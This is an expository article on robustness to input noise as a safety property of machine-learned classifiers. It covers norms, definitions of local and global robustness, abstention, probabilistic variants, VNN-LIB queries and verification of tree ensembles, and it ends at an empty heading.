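# Robustness to input noise as a safety property of machine-learned classifiers

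## What do "robust to noise" and "safe" mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a function that gives each input exactly one label from a fixed list: spam or not spam, one of the ten digits, benign or malignant. A machine-learned classifier gets its rule from examples. A classifier is robust to noise if small disturbances of an input do not change its label. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, partly because these models are fragile and partly because the property is generic. People use machine learning for tasks they cannot define mathematically, so nobody can write down in full what it means to recognise a cat. But one can write down and check a more modest requirement, that a picture of a cat should keep its label when someone turns the brightness up a little.

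### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) trained detectors on 30,000 simulated examples to judge whether two moving vehicles will collide. Each detector takes six numbers that describe the relative distance between the vehicles, the speed and starting direction of the second vehicle, and how fast each is turning. In a real car, radar, cameras and other sensors would supply these numbers. The detector returns one score for "collision" and one for "no collision". Both scores lie between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The label is the class with the higher score, so the detector reports a collision if it scores "collision" at 0.8 and "no collision" at 0.2.

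Models compute their scores in different ways. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, typically bases its scores on how often each class appeared among the training examples in the same region of the input space. A neural network usually ends with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Raw outputs of 2 and 1 become scores of about 0.73 and 0.27.

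The six numbers define a point in a six-dimensional space, which the detector divides into a region labelled "collision" and a region labelled "no collision". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Suppose an input near the boundary has scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and a slight error in the distance reading changes them to 0.49 and 0.51. The scores have hardly changed, but the label has flipped, and a braking system that receives only the label gets the opposite message. Any classifier that uses two labels has such a boundary, so a small disturbance can always push some inputs across it.

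The boundary's shape depends on the model. Ordinary decision trees test one variable at a time, which divides the input space into boxes. Their scores are constant inside a box and can jump at its edge. A neural network's scores usually change continuously, but they can change steeply. An input with a high score can therefore still be close to the boundary. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) give an example of two neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of a boundary. The network classifies one of them with high confidence, meaning that its top score is high. They treat such a pair as a fault, but they tolerate different labels for neighbouring inputs when the scores are low.

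### What counts as noise, and how large it is

Noise has ordinary physical causes. A radar pointed at an unchanging scene returns readings that vary slightly from moment to moment, and a camera's pixel values fluctuate, especially in poor light. Lossy compression discards fine detail before the image reaches the classifier. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) also lists scratches, bad weather, camera imprecision and changes of lighting or camera angle. For a speech recogniser, the equivalent is background sound.

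Rounding is also a source of noise, because a typical digital image stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and loses the values in between. But rounding makes some checks easier. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, observed that most tiny differences in the angle of a rotated image vanish once the pixels are rounded. They needed to test at most 95,496 angles to cover every rotation of up to two degrees in either direction for an image of 299 by 299 pixels.

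Robustness to noise does not assume an attacker. Much of the research began with adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an input that make a classifier fail. Huang and colleagues point out that resizing, cropping or a change of light can also produce them, although the name suggests an opponent who picks them. The usual robustness property covers every disturbance up to a stated size, including the one that does most to change the label, whether it comes from a person or a dirty lens.

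"Up to a stated size" calls for a way of measuring size. Suppose noise raises one of the collision detector's readings by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the other four alone. The disturbance is then the vector δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0, 0, 0). The maximum norm takes the largest single change and ignores the sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max(0.03, 0.04) = 0.04

The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the original input and the disturbed one:

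‖δ‖₂ = √(0.03² + 0.04²) = √0.0025 = 0.05

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani limited the change in each reading separately to a noise radius ε of 0.05, so all six readings could drift by up to that much at once. The disturbed inputs fill a box around the original input, whereas a Euclidean limit would give a ball. The box allows larger changes than a ball of the same radius. For example, if all six readings drift by 0.05, the Euclidean norm of the change is 0.05 × √6, or about 0.12. They describe ε = 0.05 as a 5% change, which is right for readings on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is 2.5% of the range for the turning speeds, which run from −1 to 1.

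The two norms can differ much more for images. A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If every pixel gets one grey level brighter, a change too small to see, the maximum norm of the disturbance is 1 and its Euclidean norm is √784 = 28. If a single pixel changes by 28 levels, both norms are 28. The two disturbances are therefore the same size in the Euclidean norm, but the second is 28 times as large as the first in the maximum norm.

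Which norm to use depends on the kind of noise. The maximum norm suits a slight change in brightness across the whole image. It works badly for an example from Albarghouthi, a small white dot on a black background beside the digit. A maximum-norm limit large enough to include the dot must allow every pixel to change from black to white or white to black, so it also includes entirely black and entirely white images. A Euclidean limit can include the dot and exclude those images. Neither norm works well for a slight rotation, which leaves the digit legible but changes many pixels along its edges by a large amount. Pei and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the disturbance through its own parameter, such as the angle of rotation.

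### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers about robustness often call it a safety property, or call a robust classifier safe. They use "safe" in three different senses, and a proof that a classifier is safe in one sense may not settle whether it is safe in another.

The oldest technical use of "safety" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. There a property is a set of permitted runs, as *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A safety property forbids some bad event specified in advance, and a finite, observable run is enough to expose any violation. For example, if a factory robot must never move faster than two metres per second, a recording that ends when it reaches 2.1 proves a violation. "The robot eventually returns to its dock" is not a safety property,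 because the robot could still return after any finite recording ends.

A run of a classifier takes one input and returns one label. Local robustness, which requires the label to stay the same throughout a neighbourhood of one given input, is a safety property in this sense. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) notes that anyone who knows the given input's label can check whether a disturbed version violates local robustness by running the network once. Global robustness covers all inputs and has no fixed reference label, so a violation consists of two runs that disagree. Athavale and colleagues therefore treat it as a "2-safety" property.

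A safety property in this sense need not involve injury, so "the program never prints the letter q" counts as one. Control theorists use "safety" in a sense somewhat closer to the everyday one. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) defines it as a system staying in a set of safe states at all future times, and those states can be positions and speeds of real machinery. Someone still has to choose the set, and if it includes dangerous states, a proof that the system stays in it doesn't rule out harm.

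The second meaning of "safe", that a label is stable, developed within neural network verification, but the field began with a different meaning. According to the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), the first paper on the subject was published in 2010 by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey. The 2010 paper's test case was a network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of the end of a robot arm from its joint angles. Pulina and Tacchella called the network safe if its output always stayed within specified bounds, and in a later paper they used the name "global safety" for such a bound.

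Defining safety as keeping outputs within a range makes some sense for a robot arm, which may have a region it must not leave. Lindsey Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, was unimpressed by the definition because a line of code after the network can clamp the outputs to the required range. Kuper also could not see what safety in this sense would mean for a question like whether there is a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The objection is a good one, because a classifier's scores are probabilities with natural bounds of 0 and 1, and a collision detector that returned 0.5 and 0.5 for every pair of vehicles would satisfy them. Kuper thought a better starting point might be "local safety", a notion from Pulina and Tacchella's later work, which seemed to require that inputs close to a training example produce outputs close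 to that example's output.

Within weeks Huang and colleagues published a definition made for classifiers. Given a region around an image and a set of permitted manipulations, they call a network's decision about that image safe if none of the manipulations changes the class within the region. The region is supposed to contain only images that a human would label the same way. Huang and colleagues wanted a guarantee about an individual decision, whereas earlier work had mostly expressed a classifier's correctness as its average probability of error over likely inputs.

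*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* treats robustness as a safety property because a self-driving car's controller acts on the classifier's output, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit", so the safety of a decision depends on the classifier behaving correctly. This argument moves rather quickly from a wrong label to an unsafe car. Kuper welcomed the paper in a second post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), but objected that the method can answer questions only about a particular input and its surroundings. It cannot establish that a classifier as a whole withstands all perturbations below a given size.

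Later authors used these terms in other ways. Pei and colleagues call a model "locally safe" for an input if it passes some chosen check on every transformed version of that input, and "globally safe" if it does so for every input. This "global safety" is unrelated to Pulina and Tacchella's, which is a bound on the output. One of Pei and colleagues' checks allows the label to change. An image classifier is "k-safe" if its top label for the transformed image was among its top k labels for the original. With k = 5, the classifier could change its label for a stop sign to the one it had ranked fifth and still count as safe.

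*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses "safety case" to mean a set of environmental conditions together with the output the network should give under them. Safety engineers use the same phrase to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Usage has not settled since. Urban's lecture slides, *Abstract Interpretation* (2025), list safety and stability separately and put unchanged predictions under stability. *Advancing Neural Network Verification* (2025) kept "safe" as a verdict on a network's outputs and added a second grade, "abstract safe", for a network whose output misses the exact target class but stays within a group of outputs that the analyst has marked as safe. The second grade at least separates less serious confusions from more serious ones, for instance when a robot is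 reading road signs.

The third meaning, the one most people would expect, comes from engineering, where safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm from a whole system in its intended use. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and people have to decide, and defend, how much of it is acceptable. A classifier by itself is neither safe nor unsafe in this sense, just as a brake pad isn't until it is fitted to a vehicle. Albarghouthi makes the same point about self-driving cars. The network receives video that has already passed through several layers of encoding, and actuators with their own control software carry out its decisions, so any serious claim about the car has to cover all the software together.

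Törnblom, who worked at the aircraft maker Saab, and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote for readers who use "safety" in this third sense. They took the output bound from Pulina and Tacchella but renamed it "plausibility of range", explaining in a footnote that they wanted to avoid confusion with the meaning of "safety" in dependability engineering. They still used the heading "Safety Properties" for that section. A classifier can meet this bound without being robust. All their collision detectors met it, but the most robust of those trained on noise-free data gave the right label throughout the permitted noise for only 50.3% of the test samples.

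They also warn that satisfying both properties is "generally not sufficient to ensure safety", since system safety engineers typically impose richer requirements on software. They do claim that if engineers can trace a safety requirement to a pattern of inputs and outputs, a proof that the classifier follows that pattern can serve as evidence in a safety argument.

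## How is robustness to noise written as a precise property?

Before anyone can prove that a classifier follows a pattern of inputs and outputs, someone has to write the pattern down. For noise, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani do this in one line. Let X be the range of values a reading can take, n the number of readings, and f the function that turns an input into scores. The function is robust against noise if

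for every x in Xⁿ, and every δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) with −ε < δᵢ < ε: f(x) = f(x + δ)

In words: take any input at all, change each reading by less than ε, and the output must be exactly what it was before.

The line needs two small corrections before it fits a classifier. Since f returns scores, the equation forbids a score of 0.80 from drifting to 0.79 even if the label stays put. So write c(x) for the label and require c(x) = c(x + δ). The disturbed input can also fall outside the domain. A pixel that is already white cannot get brighter, so only disturbances that leave a valid input should count. (Most later papers also write "at most ε" where this definition has "less than ε", which matters only at the exact edge of the noise set.)

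### Why a classifier with two labels cannot satisfy it

If the domain is connected, meaning all in one piece, a classifier that gives two inputs a and b different labels cannot be robust. We can move from a to b inside the domain through a series of points p₀ = a, p₁, …, pₖ = b, with each step changing every reading by less than ε. If the classifier were robust, each point would have the same label as the one before it. Then c(a) = c(p₁) = … = c(b), which contradicts a and b having different labels. So at least one step crosses the decision boundary, and its two ends are a counterexample to robustness.

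The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to both decision trees and neural networks. It also holds for every ε above zero.

Suppose a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 answers A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards, and noise can move an input by at most ε = 0.1. The input 0.45 gets A, but noise of 0.06 moves it to 0.51, which gets B. Noise can change the answer for every input between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the domain. With ε = 0.001, such inputs make up only 0.2% of the domain, but some remain for any ε above 0.

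There are two ways to avoid this problem, but neither helps much. The first is to allow ties. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) describes artificial functions whose scores are tied across a strip as wide as ε, so that either label is acceptable there. But a classifier that must return exactly one label still has to switch labels somewhere. The second is to use a domain with gaps. If inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 never occur, the threshold classifier is globally robust for ε = 0.1. Gaps arise naturally when some inputs are categories, such as a type of vehicle. But Athavale and colleagues (2024) point out that a method that relies on such gaps cannot allow continuous readings alone to change the label, which is what a classifier for camera or radar data needs to do.

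### Weaker versions that a classifier can meet

The usual solution is local robustness, which considers a single input x instead of every input and requires c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within ε of x. The threshold classifier is locally robust at 0.3 but not at 0.45. Engineers check a list of inputs, usually from a test set, and report the share that pass. Kuper's objection that such checks give no information about the classifier as a whole still applies to a longer list. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, argue that no finite list of neighbourhoods can realistically cover a space with so many dimensions.

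One could instead keep "every input" but exempt inputs near the boundary. If the exemption covers everything within ε of the classifier's own boundary, every classifier passes, because noise of at most ε can't, by definition, change the label of an input farther away than that. Even a classifier that divides the domain into tiny cells and labels them at random would pass, with nearly every input exempt. The exemption is informative only if someone defines the exempt region on other grounds, such as where experts disagree about the right label, or at least reports its size.

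It is more practical to let the classifier abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output ⊥ that means "cannot certify". Two inputs within ε of each other must never get different real labels, but either may get ⊥. The threshold classifier meets this condition for ε = 0.1 if it answers A below 0.45, B above 0.55 and ⊥ in between.

Their networks work out when to abstain from a bound on how steeply the scores can change. Let Kᵢ be the most that the raw score yᵢ can change per unit of change in the input. If class j is in the lead, ⊥ gets the score

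y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε among the other classes i

This adds to each other class's score the most it could gain on the top class if noise raised its score and lowered the top score as fast as the bounds allow. Suppose the raw scores are 5 and 2 and both bounds are 10. For ε = 0.1, y⊥ is 2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4, which is less than 5, so the label stands and no disturbance of that size can change it. For ε = 0.2, y⊥ is 6, which is more than 5, so the network abstains.

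Certifying each input's label within a radius of ε/2 is enough to keep any two inputs with different labels at least ε apart. The midpoint between two inputs within ε of each other lies within ε/2 of both. If both labels are certified, the midpoint must share each input's label, so the two labels agree.

A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the property, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, so satisfying it means little unless we also know what share of ordinary inputs get a real label. The definition also allows noise to change the output from "collision" to ⊥, so whatever receives the output, such as a braking system, needs a sensible response to ⊥.

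The property can also exempt inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. In the 2024 version by Athavale and colleagues, if the top softmax score at x is above a threshold κ, every input within ε of x must have the same label as x. For example, let the threshold classifier's score for B be 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))). At 0.6 this is about 0.73, so any input with higher confidence is more than 0.1 from the boundary, and the property holds for ε = 0.1 and κ of about 0.73. If the curve is four times as steep, with 40 in place of 10, κ has to rise to about 0.98, although no label changes. If the scores jump straight from 0 to 1 at the boundary, no threshold below 1 works.

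Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen turn this into a measurement by searching for the lowest confidence at which a classifier is globally robust. They define confidence as the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Under either definition, a classifier whose confidence never exceeds the threshold satisfies the property trivially, because the property only covers inputs classified with confidence above the threshold.

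Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found the 2024 property too strict, because it can fail for networks that seem secure. At κ = 0.8, for example, a "collision" scored at 0.9 next to a "no collision" scored at 0.55 violates it. Their symmetric version counts a pair only if both inputs are above the threshold. On the gentler curve above, κ can then fall from 0.73 to 0.62, since the worst pair is now 0.45 and 0.55. They intend it for systems where a person inspects the low-confidence cases or the decision can wait. If the classifier abstains, returning ⊥, whenever its confidence is at or below κ, the symmetric property becomes exactly that of Leino and colleagues. The property is much less useful for a system that acts on every label, however low the confidence.

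### Why global robustness needs two runs

Global robustness has no fixed label to compare with, so each violation is a pair of conflicting runs, which a tool built for single runs cannot search for directly. Self-composition solves this problem. The verifier copies the network, including its weights, feeds x to one copy and x′ to the other, and treats the two as a single network with twice as many inputs and outputs. A pair of conflicting runs of the original network then appears as a violation in a single run of the combined network.

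Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that such "two-safety" properties are in theory not much harder to check than ordinary ones. They have been harder in practice, and Athavale and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, describe them as notoriously more computationally demanding. This is partly because the check needs two copies of the network, and partly because both inputs range over the whole domain, whereas a local check stays inside a small box.

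### A stable label, a correct label and a steady score

A classifier that reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, and keeps doing so under all permitted noise, is locally robust at that image even though the label is wrong. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) define "classification robustness" as c(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x, where y is the true label. This is a stronger requirement than local robustness, because a label that is correct throughout the noise set is also constant there. But someone has to supply y, and y has to remain the right answer for every disturbed version of the image, which is doubtful for a digit halfway between a 7 and a 9.

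When correctness is averaged over many images, it no longer implies that labels are stable. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish two properties. "Correctness-preservation" requires accuracy to be no lower on disturbed images than on the originals. "Prediction-preservation" requires labels to stay the same as often as they do under minimal changes. In their small example, the image classifier ResNet50 correctly labels one of three original pictures and two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy is a third both times, so it preserves correctness. But it gives one of the six versions a different label from the original, while all the least altered versions keep their original labels, so it does not preserve predictions.

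A Lipschitz bound limits the scores and leaves the label out of it. It requires

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for some constant L, so small disturbances can cause only small changes in score. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an unclear digit that a network scores at 51% for 7. One disturbance lowers this to 49%, and the label flips to 9. Another raises it to 91%, and the label stays at 7. Suppose each disturbance has size 0.05 and L is 1, which allows the score for 7 to change by 0.05. The fall to 49% respects the bound and changes the label. The rise to 91% breaks the bound and leaves the label alone.

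Measurements by Casadio and colleagues show the same difference between limiting score changes and keeping the label stable. They trained small networks with a penalty for breaking a Lipschitz bound, then ran a verifier on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. The scores stayed within a fixed limit on how far they could move for every clothing image, but only 34% of the images kept the correct label throughout the noise range. For traffic signs the figures were 97% and 4.5%. The limit was loose, at 10 points on raw outputs that could run from −100 to 100, which probably explains much of the gap. A Lipschitz bound does guarantee a stable label once the leading score is far enough ahead, which is the calculation behind ⊥.

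### Probability in place of a guarantee

Probabilistic robustness replaces "every disturbance" with a probability. Someone chooses a distribution for the noise δ and a tolerated failure rate τ, and the classifier must satisfy

P(c(x + δ) = y) ≥ 1 − τ

At the input 0.45, with noise δ spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the threshold classifier's label changes whenever δ is at least 0.05. That happens a quarter of the time, so the label stays the same with probability 0.75.

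The input can be random as well. Suppose all inputs from 0 to 1 are equally likely and the classifier labels undisturbed inputs correctly. Then random noise leaves the label unchanged 95% of the time, 80% of inputs are locally robust, and the classifier is not globally robust. These results all describe the same classifier at the same noise radius, so "95% robust" on its own could mean several things.

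Casadio and colleagues sample random points around each image and report the average share that satisfy a chosen property. This share was 100% for a property that limits score changes and over 98% for one that sets a requirement on the true class's score. They called such results deceptively high because random samples in a high-dimensional space seldom hit the trickier failures.

### Noise sets that are not boxes

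A box-shaped noise set lets every pixel change independently. That suits electronic noise in a sensor, but shadows and camera movements affect many pixels together. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) leaves the shape of the noise set open. In its template, a counterexample is an input that belongs to an allowed set, lies close enough to the original by a chosen measure, and produces a chosen misbehaviour.

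Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write each disturbance as a function with a few parameters, much as Pei and colleagues did with the angle of rotation. Brightness adds one number to every pixel, translation shifts the picture by whole pixels, and occlusion blackens a small square. A change of contrast can be written the same way, by multiplying every pixel's distance from mid-grey by one number. For a 28-by-28 image, the box has 784 free numbers and the brightness set has one, so the label may stay the same under a large change of brightness but change within a much smaller box.

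They also state that no non-trivial classifier is globally robust to any non-trivial disturbance, which is too broad if taken literally. A classifier that ignores the nine pixels at the centre of the image is globally robust to a black 3-by-3 square placed there, and it can still use any number of labels. The claim is right for brightness, but only because pixels have a maximum value. Repeatedly brightening any image eventually turns it completely white, so small steps connect every image to the white one, and a globally robust classifier would have to give them all the same label.

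Camera motion is harder to express in pixels, because near objects shift more than distant ones and new things come into view. Seshia and colleagues suggest describing the scene instead. Let s list the positions of the cars, pedestrians and other features of the scene, and let R be a procedure that renders s as an image. The noise set then consists of the images R(s′) for all scenes s′ close to s. If s includes the camera's position, moving the camera slightly changes only a few entries of s but perhaps thousands of pixels.

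A generative model, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers, can replace R. The verifier must then analyze both the generator and the classifier, and its proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator draws rain inaccurately, the proof is weak evidence that the classifier is robust to real rain.

### Where ε comes from

*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties, uses ε = 0.005 for images of digits whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. This is about 1.3 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so for images stored in whole levels the proof covers a change of one level up or down.

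Sensor data can give a better reason for choosing a particular ε. An engineer can point the sensor at an unchanging scene, record many readings and measure their spread. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then ε = 3σ covers 99.7% of the errors in a single reading. But the property covers a noisy input only if every error in it is within ε. Six independent readings all stay within 3σ about 98% of the time, and 784 independent pixels do so only about 12% of the time. Setting ε = 5σ raises the coverage for the 784-pixel image to over 99.9%. No finite ε covers normal noise completely, and readings of a fixed scene don't measure slow drift or the effect of dirt that later collects on the lens.

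Hu and colleagues took human perception as the standard instead. They showed pictures to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They scored each change to a picture from 0 to 1 by the estimated loss of image quality to a viewer, and looked for the score at which people's answers became significantly worse. With artificial frost, human accuracy held until the score reached 0.84, and agreement with people's answers for the unchanged pictures held until 0.91. On a set of pictures with much lower resolution, both limits were 0.61, so the limits do not transfer from one kind of image to another.

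Their test requires 95% confidence that accuracy does not fall at all. ResNet50 failed it under random pixel noise, even though its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, which was within the error of the estimate.

These limits cannot be used directly as the ε of a box, because they measure the visible change between two pictures rather than the change in each pixel. They also reflect what a person can cope with at a glance, whereas sensor data show what will actually happen to the input. If fog is too thick for people, a classifier can fail in it and still meet the human standard, but the car still has to drive through the fog or stop.

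The training data also limit how large ε can be. If two examples with different labels lie no more than 2ε apart, no classifier can be correct and robust at both, because it would have to give both labels to the point halfway between them.

### Handing the property to a verifier

To prove that no permitted disturbance changes the label, verifiers search for one that does. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how verifiers interpret VNN-LIB, the common language for such searches. The network is stored in a separate file, and the VNN-LIB file describes what would count as a counterexample. The property is false if the verifier finds an input that fits this description, and it holds if the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such input exists.

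For local robustness at a picture of a 7, the file gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 784 pixels, then adds the condition that some other digit gets the highest score. Vehicle splits this into nine queries, one for each of the other digits.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output. Anyone who wanted to check global robustness had to merge two copies of the network into a single file first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file is not the one people deploy, and that a verifier cannot carry over what it works out about one copy to the other. In version 2.0 a query can declare the second copy directly. For the threshold classifier, leaving out the version number and the limits of the domain, it looks like this:

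```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1])
  (declare-output V float32 [2]))
(assert (<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (> Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (> V[1] V[0]))
```

The query asks for two inputs, at most 0.1 apart, of which X gets label A and U gets label B. The impossibility proof shows that the search will succeed, for instance with 0.45 and 0.51. One more line makes the question worth asking. With two labels, a confidence above 0.8 means that the raw scores differ by more than ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39:

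```
(assert (> (- Y[0] Y[1]) 1.39))
```

The search now accepts only a confident A next to a B, and a second query with the labels swapped covers a confident B next to an A. Adding a matching line for V gives the symmetric version. With three or more labels, confidence depends on the exponentials of all the scores. The query language has no exponential function, so the network file must include the softmax step and the verifier must support it.

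Version 2.0 also allows multiple inputs, such as a picture and data about it, multiple outputs, and conditions on values inside the network. A query can compare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. It can state which type of number the network uses, or explicitly allow the verifier to calculate with ideal real numbers even though the deployed program will round. Sources disagree on whether version 2.0 adds arithmetic operations. Roy and colleagues write that the operations are those of version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the additions. All the benchmarks in the 2026 competition's main track came with a version 2.0 specification.

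Queries in the language can still only be used to check whether a counterexample exists, not to measure how common counterexamples are. The language therefore cannot express probabilistic robustness or the average requirements of Hu and colleagues.

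## How can robustness be proved for a tree ensemble?

If the readings are continuous, a noise set contains infinitely many inputs, so a program cannot test them one by one. But a decision tree divides the inputs into finitely many boxes, and the scores are constant within each box. Each box belongs to one leaf, the end of a path through the tree, and the tests along that path, such as "is the distance at most 0.3?", set the sides of the box. To verify a single tree, a program only has to list the leaves whose boxes meet the noise set and check whether they all have the same label. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

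A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately, on random parts of the data, and averages their outputs. A gradient boosting machine trains its trees in sequence, so that each corrects errors of the earlier ones, and usually applies softmax to the total. Verification uses only the trained trees, so it works in much the same way for both kinds of model. Where one box from each tree overlaps, the overlap is also a box, and the ensemble's scores are constant within it.

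Robustness is difficult to prove for a tree ensemble because the trees' leaves can combine in so many ways. A tree of depth *d* has up to 2ᵈ leaves, so 20 trees of depth 10 allow up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10⁶⁰.

### Following the paths

VoTE, the "Verifier of Tree Ensembles" that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built for their collision detectors, relies on many of these combinations being impossible. Their smallest example has two trees and one variable, x. Tree 1 splits at 0 and tree 2 splits at 5. No number is both at most 0 and greater than 5, so only three of the four combinations can occur. To turn the example into a classifier, suppose the trees give class A the scores below and class B the remainder:

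| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Inputs | Average score for A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0: 0.3 | x ≤ 5: 0.8 | x ≤ 0 | 0.55 | A |
| x > 0: 0.7 | x ≤ 5: 0.8 | 0 < x ≤ 5 | 0.75 | A |
| x > 0: 0.7 | x > 5: 0.2 | x > 5 | 0.45 | B |
| x ≤ 0: 0.3 | x > 5: 0.2 | none | 0.25 | none |

For the input 4.5 with ε = 1, the search starts with the noise set, the interval from 3.5 to 5.5, and a running total of 0. Tree 1's left branch requires x ≤ 0, which no point in the interval satisfies, so VoTE drops that branch and every combination that includes it. The right branch keeps the whole interval and adds 0.7 to the total.

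Tree 2 then cuts the interval at 5. From 3.5 to 5 it adds 0.8, so the average is 0.75 and the label is A. Above 5 it adds 0.2, so the average is 0.45 and the label is B. The classifier is therefore not robust at 4.5, and 5.2 is a counterexample. At x = 3 the noise set runs from 2 to 4, entirely within the middle region, so the same search proves that the label is stable.

The search is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, because it covers every region that overlaps the noise set. This assumes that the tool and the deployed model round numbers in the same way. The search is also complete, meaning that it settles every case given enough time. VoTE speeds up the search by exploring the smaller piece of a split box first, since that piece is likely to become empty sooner. On models that classify handwritten digits, this made the search up to 12 times as fast as always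 exploring the left branch first.

### A fast bound and its limits

A much quicker calculation ignores the combinations. Tree 1's score for A lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and tree 2's lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the average must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. VoTE visits each leaf only once to find these bounds. They are sound because no tree's score can fall outside its own range.

The bound can also be inconclusive. Suppose the score for A must never fall below 0.4. The lowest score that can occur is 0.45, so the requirement holds. But the lower bound is 0.25, which comes from the impossible combination in the table, so it cannot be used to prove the requirement. VoTE then has to search through the regions instead.

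Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked that every score lay between 0 and 1. The bound was enough to decide this for random forests within a fraction of a second, but it was too loose for boosted models, and the full search took up to 8,750 seconds on a collision detector.

Their soundness proof for the bound also has a gap, because it assumes that raising the trees' totals can never lower a final score. This holds for averaging but not for softmax, where a higher total for one class lowers the scores of the others. Suppose the totals for two classes can each be anything from 0 to 2. Softmax gives both classes a score of 0.5 when both totals are 0 and also when both are 2, so the bound would put both scores at exactly 0.5. Yet totals of 2 and 0 give the first class a score of about 0.88. A verifier can avoid the problem by comparing the totals themselves, since the largest one decides the label.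 The 2019 study's robustness results are unaffected because they come from the search through regions.

### The collision detectors

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked each detector on 3,000 test samples at ε = 0.05 to find the share that provably keep the right label throughout the noise set, usually called certified accuracy. They then retrained the detectors after adding 25 copies of every training example, each with random noise of up to 0.05 in every reading. The table shows results for five of the twelve models, with noise-free training before each arrow and noisy training after it.

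| Model | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Proof time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, depth 10, 20 trees | 90.4 → 89.3 | 48.9 → 59.4 | 56 → 209 |
| Forest, depth 10, 25 trees | 90.0 → 89.1 | 50.3 → 60.0 | 286 → 904 |
| Forest, depth 20, 25 trees | 94.5 → 93.7 | 29.6 → 32.7 | 2,520 → 53,387 |
| Boosted, depth 5, 20 trees | 93.4 → 92.7 | 44.5 → 50.7 | 1 → 2 |
| Boosted, depth 15, 25 trees | 96.0 → 94.8 | 33.8 → 32.5 | 511 → 1,642 |

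The most accurate forest labelled 94.5% of the samples correctly, but permitted noise could change the label of more than two thirds of those. Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. They have more thresholds, so a sample is more likely to lie close to one. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspected that the trees had fitted the noise-free examples too tightly, so they tried training with noisy copies.

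Some of these failures may be correct changes of label. If two vehicles narrowly miss each other, shifting all six readings by 0.05 may describe a pair that does collide, and the label should then change. The study doesn't separate these cases from real errors, so even a perfect detector might score well below 100%.

Training on noisy copies of the examples raised certified accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points, with the largest gain in a shallow forest. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, with the largest drop in the boosted models of depth 15, which also became slightly less robust. Proofs took longer because the extra examples lengthened many branches that had ended before the maximum depth in the forests trained without noise. The slowest proof went from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours.

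### Handwritten digits

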